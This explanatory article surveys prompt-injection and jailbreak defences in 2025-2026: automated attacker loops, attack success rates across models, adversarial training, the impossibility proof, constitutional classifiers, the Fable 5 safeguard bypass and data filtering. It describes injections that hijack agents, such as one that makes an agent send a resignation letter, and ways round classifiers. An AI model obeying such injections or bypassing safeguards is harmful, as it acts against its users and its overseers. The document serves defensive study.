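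Developers use examples to train models to ignore hidden instructions. They might ask a model to summarise a product review in which they have planted an unrelated instruction, and reward it for writing the same summary it would have written without the instruction. A model trained only on crude instructions may still obey subtle ones, so in adversarial training developers search for the strongest attacks they can find, which is the slow and expensive part, and train the model on those.

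### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company automated this search. It trained a language model to attack the browser agent, in a loop with five steps:

1. The attacker writes a candidate injection, such as an email for the agent to find in the user's inbox.
2. A simulator works out how the agent would behave if it read that email, and returns the agent's full *trace*, meaning its reasoning and its actions.
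3. The attacker uses the trace to revise the email, and repeats this several times before it settles on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker when an attack works, so that its later attacks improve.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that still beat it. The new version then becomes the target.

The trace gives the attacker much more information than a pass or fail would. For example, if the agent treated an email as suspicious because it mentioned a bank transfer too early, the attacker can mention it later. Outside attackers don't have this advantage, because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning. Reinforcement learning also suits attacks that succeed only at the end of a long task. OpenAI's attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

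In one attack that it found, an email in the user's inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

In December 2025 OpenAI gave all Atlas users a model trained against a new class of attacks found by this loop, and strengthened the safeguards around it. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so its account shows that the loop finds weaknesses but not how many remain.

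OpenAI expects the work to continue for years. It compares prompt injection to web scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid broad requests, such as telling it to review their emails and do whatever is necessary. Ma and colleagues' tests support the advice about broad requests.

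### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, showing Claude web pages with planted instructions and rewarding it for recognising and refusing to follow them, even when they sound urgent or official. Classifiers scan all untrusted content that reaches the model, including hidden text and manipulated images, and change Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack. Human testers look for new attacks, and Anthropic says they consistently find more creative ones than automated systems do.

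When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it tested four models against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5. The safeguards from the extension's first release lowered these rates only to 10.8% and 7.6%, while improved safeguards lowered them to 1.9% and 1.4%.

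Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 therefore removed about 40% of the successful attacks, while adding the improved product-level safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 removed about 86%. At that point, the safeguards contributed more than the better model did. Anthropic still called an attack success rate of about 1% a meaningful risk.

Anthropic later added auto mode, which uses two checks. The first inspects the model's input, such as a web page, for planted instructions. The second inspects the model's next action and blocks it if it looks dangerous. An attack has to get past both, and they are less likely to share a weakness than two filters on the same text, although EchoLeak did get past a system with several layers of defense.

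### One attempt and a hundred

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The success rate rose to 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. Attacks on some competing models succeeded in as many as 92% of cases.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success would be:

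- after 10 attempts, 1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38%;
- after 100 attempts, 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The first result is close to the measured 33.6%, but the second is far above the measured 63%, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks never succeed in 37% of the scenarios and succeed on 7.5% of attempts in the rest. The success rates would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would also fit, and attacks might succeed in some of the resistant scenarios after a thousand attempts. But the figures are hard to explain unless attacks are much less likely to succeed in some scenarios than in others.

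Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, though it would have been nearly 100% if the attempts were independent. With safeguards, the chance of a success in 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts.

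This matters to anyone deciding how to use an agent, because a low average failure rate may combine quite safe tasks with others that fail repeatedly. Testing the failed tasks further would help more than calculating another average.

Attackers can also send one email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic points out. If each agent had an independent 0.2% chance of obeying the email's hidden instructions, the attacker could expect two successes. But agents that run on the same weights tend to react alike, so most emails would probably fail almost everywhere and a few would work on a large share of the inboxes.

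### Progress from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1

Claude models eventually did so well on Gray Swan's older benchmark that it no longer distinguished them, and Anthropic stopped using it. Its replacement grew out of public contests in which people attack agents that read emails, web pages or code. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes one contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts. Gray Swan built the new benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several developers. Its first version used 28 further scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they tended to work against several models.

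According to the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded in 3.1% of cases, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some, so any difference in safeguards does not seem to favour Anthropic.

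Anthropic's own browser test has 129 scenarios and allows 10 attempts at each. The table shows the models with extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

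About 48 of 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. These were again concentrated in a few scenarios, with all of them coming from 11 in which about four in ten attempts succeeded.

Newer models are not always more robust. Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5 but resisted more of these attacks. Mythos 5 set a record on Gray Swan's benchmark when Anthropic released it in June 2026, but in the browser without safeguards it did almost as badly as Opus 4.8. According to the blog post *Claude Opus 4.8 Is Not Safer Than 4.7. Its Harness Is*, Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 without safeguards. Regression tests after a model change should therefore include prompt injection.

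No attack succeeded against auto mode in 129 scenarios, but that result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. Fable 5.1 also had no failures in auto mode on a later version of the test with 110 scenarios. Anthropic's testers had developed the attacks in that version against the older Opus 4.7 and reused them without adapting them to the newer models.

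Results also change with the test. Gray Swan later added attacks and scenarios from newer contests, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. On this larger version, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate so far, 1.0%, according to Anthropic's September 2026 system card. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan also found that some runs labeled as having no extended reasoning had used it. In a test of agents that control a computer, the published rate for Opus 5 without extended reasoning was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in the corrected September figures.

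Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 two months later, when it released *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### The same models against a stronger attacker

The most sobering result in the September system card comes from coding agents. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, while the scenarios stayed the same.

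| Model | Successful attempts, earlier attacker | Successful attempts, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with input checks | Scenarios it still broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 resisted about 97% of the earlier attacker's attempts but only 9% of the new attacker's, although the model had not changed. The 97% figure had depended on the earlier attacker as much as on Opus 5. The input checks blocked most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but with 200 attempts the attacker still got through in every scenario.

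Anthropic considers this a stress test that favours the attacker, because Shade practised on the same scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually do not know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated failures may give them away. This argument is good for one company's internal system but weaker for a popular browser agent, because an attacker can subscribe to the product, practise in private, and then use only the attacks that worked.

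Fable 5.1's figures describe two models, because a misuse classifier passed about 64% of its requests in the stronger test to the older Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This suggests the new weights are much more robust, but those requests aren't a fair sample, because the classifier had removed the ones that looked most like hacking. It also makes no difference to the user which model followed the attacker's instructions. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another.

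### Better adversarial training

Adaptive attackers have beaten many published defences, including some that did very well in their developers' own tests. One was Meta-SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, call the best-defended earlier model. In published results, fixed attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues identify two faults in its training and try to correct both.

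The first fault concerns the goal of the training. Each training example has a prompt with a planted instruction and two possible replies. The good reply answers the user, and the bad one obeys the instruction. A common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original model, the *reference*:

margin = β × [log(odds of the good reply, new model) − log(odds of the good reply, reference)]

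The odds are the probability of the good reply divided by the probability of the bad one, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. Training changes the model less when the margin is larger.

Using the original model as the reference helps preserve the model's other abilities, but the original is easy to hijack. Suppose it gives the bad reply nine times as often as the good one, and training reverses that ratio. The odds of the good reply have improved 81-fold, so DPO treats the example as almost finished. But if these are the only two replies, the new model still obeys the attacker one time in ten.

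SecPO differs from DPO only in giving the reference model the prompt without the planted instruction, since a perfectly secure model would reply as if the instruction were not there. On that clean prompt, the reference model might favour the good reply by 999 to 1, so the new model's 9 to 1 is still poor by comparison. With β set to 1, the strength of the correction on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.01 under DPO and 0.99 under SecPO.

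The second fault was that Meta-SecAlign had been trained on weak, fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues used another model to search for strong attacks during training, with up to 240 candidates for each example.

They applied both changes to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and tested the trained model on AgentDojo's simulated workplace with an adaptive attacker that had 800 attempts per task. The attacker succeeded in 8.8% of tasks against the trained model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Across three kinds of adaptive attack, the highest success rates were 13.3% against the trained model and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. On nine tests of ordinary abilities such as mathematics and tool use, the trained model did about as well as the original.

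This is strong evidence that better training can achieve much more than earlier work suggested. In these tests the model was about as secure as GPT-5.5, which Chen and colleagues estimate to be at least 100 times larger. But Gray Swan's coding results show that a model's measured security can change a lot when somebody builds a better attacker. The main tests also assume that attackers cannot see the model's weights, but Chen and colleagues have published them. They do report improved resistance to some attacks that use the weights. Their definition of the problem also leaves out cases where the agent has to decide for itself which text to trust, or where the user wants it to follow an instruction in an email, as users often do.

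### What the impossibility proof shows

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The measurements support his claim about specific cases. A reader disputed the claim about the general case, saying that the paper Schneier linked to was about jailbreaks and that other model designs might avoid the problem.

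A paper from June 2026 addresses injection directly. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical version of the NCSC's point that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. They make three assumptions about the model:

- It turns trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of vectors, called *embeddings*, and processes them together.
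- Nothing in its design keeps a permanent record of where each piece of text came from.
- Its decisions to refuse a request, use a tool or save something to memory come out of this shared processing.

Most current language models fit this description. Pant and colleagues want to guarantee that these decisions depend only on what the untrusted text means, and never on how an attacker has worded or encoded it.

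The argument has three steps. First, the model can't always tell from its internal vectors which text to trust. The lowest possible error in guessing the source of a vector, if both sources are equally likely, is:

error = ½ × (1 − total variation distance)

The total variation distance measures how different the two sets of vectors are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At 0.98, even the best possible guesser would assign a vector to the wrong set 1% of the time. The raw vectors overlap because instructions and data use many of the same words. In three models' vocabularies, between 62% and 82% of the tokens found in system prompts also appeared in users' messages. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains in the deeper layers, where the model also uses context.

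Second, untrusted text has to influence the model's decisions, because an agent that ignored every web page would be useless. Third, an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways, and training can cover only some of them, so good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

In the third step, Pant and colleagues argue convincingly that no amount of training on examples can prove that a model will resist every attack. But they then conclude that the model must fail on some wording, which does not follow. A model that always declines to use tools, whatever it reads, would be a poor browser agent, but it meets all three assumptions and has the required property perfectly.

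The property is also different from resistance to prompt injection. An agent that obeyed every planted instruction, however it was phrased, would satisfy the definition because its decisions would depend only on meaning, while one that rejected a harmless calendar invitation because of its odd spelling would violate it. In a small experiment, Pant and colleagues tried five attacks on two open models, and both models refused every time. The attacks did change the wording and length of the replies, which shows that untrusted text can influence a model but not that it can take control.

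The proof doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed, and it is compatible with a rate of one in a billion or 90%. A low measured rate doesn't refute the proof, because it covers only the attacks that somebody tried. The measured rate helps estimate how often a known kind of attack will work on an ordinary user, but a bank can't use it to predict how its agent would hold up against someone who spends three months looking for a new kind of attack.

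In July 2026, Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". Cherny was comparing it with earlier models, so his remark is compatible with Willison's advice to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

### Keeping instructions and data apart inside the model

The proof does not cover models with a different design, such as ASIDE (Zverev and colleagues, 2025). In an ordinary model, the word "send" starts out as the same vector whether the user typed it or a web page contained it. ASIDE transforms the vectors of all data before they enter the first layer, so the two versions of "send" differ from the start. The attacker controls the words on the page but not the transformation, so they cannot make the page's text look like the user's.

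ASIDE gives the model a reliable label, which deals with the first step of Pant and colleagues' proof. But the labeled text still passes through the same layers and can still affect what the model does, so they seem too generous when they write that ASIDE provides exactly the separation their theorem calls for. As with ordinary labels, the model has to learn from examples to give that text no authority. A label that nobody can forge should make this easier to learn, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it.

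A stricter approach is to put gates on *attention*, the mechanism a model uses to draw on other parts of the text as it processes each word. A gate could keep untrusted text out of the part of the computation that decides whether to use a tool. If the gate were built into the model's structure, an attacker could not open it by changing the wording of the text.

The difficulty is deciding what the gate should let through. An agent looking for the cheapest flight has to use the prices on a page to choose which button to click. The agent can't do the job if the gate blocks the prices, but if the gate lets them through, a dishonest site can still send the agent to the wrong flight with a false price. A workable gate would have to allow only certain kinds of information, much as CaMeL does with software outside the model.

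Like Microsoft's red team, Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, in which a computer runs an attacker's data as if it were code. Programmers added checks to their software, chip makers blocked code from running in parts of memory, and new programming languages eventually ruled out the error altogether. Attackers got around several early measures, and the combined defenses took about three decades to work well. Researchers identified prompt injection only around 2022.

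## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with and without guardrails

In a jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, the attacker is the user. The harm depends on what the model can do once it breaks its rules, and by 2026 some models were very capable. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a group of organisations that defend important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a more capable successor under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted users.

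Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at *distillation*, the mass collection of a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic removes some of these classifiers for Mythos 5. Differences between the two therefore come from the guardrails and not from training, so comparing them shows the benefits and drawbacks of guardrails unusually clearly.

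When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Developers who call the model directly get a refusal unless they turn on this *fallback* (Anthropic, 2026). Another classifier covers work on building frontier AI models, because Anthropic worries about speeding up AI developers with weaker safeguards.

The fallback makes a large difference in cybersecurity. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired so consistently in such tests that Anthropic considers Fable 5 no more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8. In a test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 steps.

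### How to build a constitutional classifier

Fable 5's classifiers follow a method from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with a *constitution*, a plain-language list of the kinds of content the classifier should allow or block. For chemical weapons, allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while forbidden content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals. The classifier needs examples of both kinds of content because one trained only on forbidden examples might flag all chemistry.

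Developers then need many examples of each kind, but real requests for weapons are rare. They therefore use a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse to write requests for every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them, and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques. Another model generates new attacks. Anthropic also included harmless texts from contractors to teach the classifier what ordinary requests look like.

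The next step is to train a language model on these examples to recognise harmful content. In the 2025 design, one classifier read the user's request and another read the answer. The second scored the answer after each token, estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful. The software could therefore stop an answer mid-sentence, without making users wait for a check at the end.

Someone also has to choose the threshold, the score above which the software blocks a message. Even a low rate of false positives affects many harmless users, so a common approach is to choose an acceptable rate first and set the threshold to match. In later work, Anthropic's researchers set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

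Finally, people try to break the system. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that works on most questions in a field. A trick that works once is much less useful to a novice trying to make a weapon, who would need many correct, detailed answers and could not easily recognise a wrong one. In an estimated total of over 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

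One participant seemed to have succeeded because the software around the classifier let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

Much of the method's appeal is that when a new danger appears, developers can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

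### Lower cost and fewer refusals

The classifiers in that contest refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which covered chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the new classifiers and 14% without them. The new classifiers raised the share of refused requests on Claude's website by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The contest didn't test this version, so the 2025 results don't show that one system was both as robust as the first version and as practical as the second.

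*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor in January 2026. The paper describes attacks that got past the older design because its classifiers examined requests and answers separately, and an answer can look harmless without the question. The new design examines both together, which made it more robust but required about 50% more compute.

Anthropic then reduced the compute the checks needed in two ways. It arranged them in two stages, so that a check needing little compute screens everything and passes what it flags to a more accurate one. It also made the first check a *linear probe*, which reads the main model's internal activity while the model writes. The probe multiplies each number in that activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe needs almost no extra compute.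 In one example it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers because the probe tends to make different mistakes than the second classifier.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaks per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
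|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One check of both together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The new design's clearest improvement is that it uses less computation. Most of the fall in refusals must come from something other than the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests.

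The evidence for greater robustness is also limited. Testers found one serious break in the final system in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours. At the older design's rate, they would have expected to find about four, but there was still about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

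A successful jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack on the older classifiers and 49% under another. The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggests attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

### Attacks on Fable 5 before and after launch

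Anthropic used the same arrangement for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, a probe followed by a classifier, and weighted the training examples towards long agent tasks. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Anthropic wanted the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. It didn't expect to make jailbreaks impossible, and planned to update the classifiers quickly if somebody published a universal jailbreak.

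At launch, Anthropic announced that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that effort went into attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5. The public contest on Opus 4.8 drew about 100,000 attempts, two of which broke the safeguards on a single, relatively simple task. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, but a determined criminal might be able to do both.

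The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress, and its testers got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about offensive cybersecurity within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. They were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that these interim results do not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

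Anthropic compared the models more directly using an automated attacker, which had up to 400 turns to get each model to complete a short cybersecurity task and could backtrack when blocked. With each model's normal safeguards in place, the attacker succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. This is good evidence that Fable 5's stricter classifiers make attacks harder, although many of the tasks were simple.

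Anthropic also began keeping all requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days, which lets staff look for attacks spread over many requests. This includes data from business customers who use the models through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic keeps some data for longer, and advises companies on what the rule means for their own risk. For a company with confidential files, the rule may matter more than an occasional refusal.

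Three days after the launch, the US government restricted exports of both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

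Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. Opus 4.8 and models from two other companies found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the one demonstration attack that Fable 5 had produced. In its view, the researchers had only reached the *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through. The margin works like a fence set back from a cliff, which stops people before they reach the edge.

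The comparison with weaker models supports Anthropic's argument about this particular bypass, but it does not rule out that someone could extend the technique. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions.

The dispute arose partly because companies and governments had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed a scale based on how much the jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others can find the technique. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

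### What users lose

According to Anthropic, the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The January system refused far less often, at 0.05% of requests, though the two figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. Fable 5's classifiers also cover much more. Anthropic initially blocked almost all of biology for Fable 5, whereas it had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons.

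The 5% is also an average, and the rate varies widely between users. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist would see one most of the time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5 costs twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. Biologists therefore had little reason to pay for it.

The classifiers also made the model hard for outsiders to measure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects the experience of several testing organisations:

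- Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index.
- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of them.
- Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.
- ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests, because the 30-day rule would have left its secret questions with Anthropic.

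Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once using Opus 4.8's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused and once counting every refusal as a failure. The overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions in an ordinary science exam.

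Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the choice by arguing that "the alternative to Fable was never Mythos". Without these classifiers, Mowshowitz argues, Anthropic would have given the public Opus 100% of the time instead of about 5%. This is a strong reason to release the model with imperfect guardrails but, as Mowshowitz accepts, a weaker reason to leave them imperfect, since most blocked requests are harmless.

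The guardrails also lower performance on some tasks unrelated to the dangerous subjects. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again with identical weights. It published scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents, according to TechSpot. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that the test's tasks include physics simulations, mathematical proofs and code for graphics chips, but no cybersecurity.

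Each score has a standard error of about two points, so two equally good models would show a gap this large about 7% of the time. Anthropic has confirmed, however, that its cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap by intervening in some tasks. It attributes the interventions to earlier, less precise safeguards, so the gap may be smaller for the version people now use.

The fallback can also make an answer less safe. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. The successful prompt injections that came through Opus 4.8 in Gray Swan's coding test had the same cause. Sending a suspicious request to a weaker model limits how much the answer can help an attacker, but the weaker model may have worse judgment. Refusing the request would avoid this problem,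 but harmless users who trigger the fallback would then get no answer.

### The August retraining

In August, Anthropic reduced the classifier's false positives in biology. Its staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from internal and external experts, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

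Fable 5 can now help people understand lab results, symptoms and school biology, and can give doctors and nurses more support. It still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers gained much less. The improvement for users is well documented, but the evidence on safety is less complete. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests but gave no figure for how many it missed.

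Fable 5's weights stayed the same throughout. A company can loosen an overly strict guardrail within weeks and tighten one just as quickly, as Anthropic did in June. The model's trained refusals are harder to adjust separately but more precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, tested without the production classifiers, refused none of the sensitive but harmless requests. It also gave an unacceptable answer to about 5% of plainly harmful requests, before any attempt at a jailbreak. The trained model seems to distinguish well between ordinary requests, while the classifiers provide most of the resistance to people trying to deceive it.

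The newer version, Fable 5.1, also has looser rules for cybersecurity. It is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in the compiled form that companies distribute. Outside testers still found it hard to misuse. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing it and did not get a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the testers produced a working attack, but only with crucial help from a less capable model.

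### Why not remove the dangerous knowledge?

Guardrails leave the dangerous abilities in the weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without classifiers. Anthropic believes a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's abilities in biology. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and nobody can force them to run it with guardrails. A model that had never learned how to make a biological weapon would be safer in both situations.

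One way to achieve this is *unlearning*, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. In a method called circuit breaking, developers train the model on harmful and harmless texts, preserving its internal activity on the harmless ones and scrambling it on the harmful ones. But the knowledge often comes back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undo existing techniques of this kind. Earlier research suggests this happens because training a finished model tends to make shallow changes that mask its abilities without removing them.

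O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from acquiring dangerous knowledge by filtering its pretraining data, using weapons-related biology as their example. A program first searched every document for suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks, and a small classifier could examine the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

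The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on either filtered or unfiltered data. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology, and the team observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning this material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much training as models protected by the best existing methods could withstand.

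This is the strongest result so far for a model-level fix to this problem, because it still works when an attacker can change the weights. But it has an important gap: a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped, but no defence the team tested held up when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information.

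The result also may not carry over to a model like Mythos 5. The experiments used small models and tested mainly what those models knew, whereas Mythos 5 can work out things that nobody taught it. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using unpublished data. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, but they outperformed specialised protein models by reasoning about the biology. A filter that removed documents about weapons might leave most of that ability intact, since it probably depends on broad knowledge of biology and general reasoning skill.

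Filtering is even less promising for cybersecurity. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding the program, so removing everything useful to an attacker from the training data would also remove much of what makes the model a good programmer. Neither 2026 release is evidence that filtering has solved the problem for the most capable models. Anthropic judged that the model underlying Fable 5.1 could still meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, despite any filtering of its training data.

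Filtering pretraining data is also hard to correct. When Anthropic found that it had blocked too much biology, it retrained a classifier. If it had left the same material out of pretraining, it would have had to teach the model the missing subjects afterwards or train a new one. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it hallucinate more, so fine-tuning is a poor way to add them.

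### Who is asking

Even a perfect removal method would take the knowledge away from everyone, including people who need it for good purposes. Scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A request for help with such work may be identical to one from somebody planning an attack, so no amount of training would let a classifier distinguish them by the text alone.

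Anthropic handles this by giving different users different access. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers a version with looser safeguards for biology, and a similar programme covers cybersecurity. Anthropic forbids some requests for everyone. For less clear-cut requests, it decides based on who the user is and what their organisation does. It could instead train two separate models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, but it would have to pay for pretraining twice.

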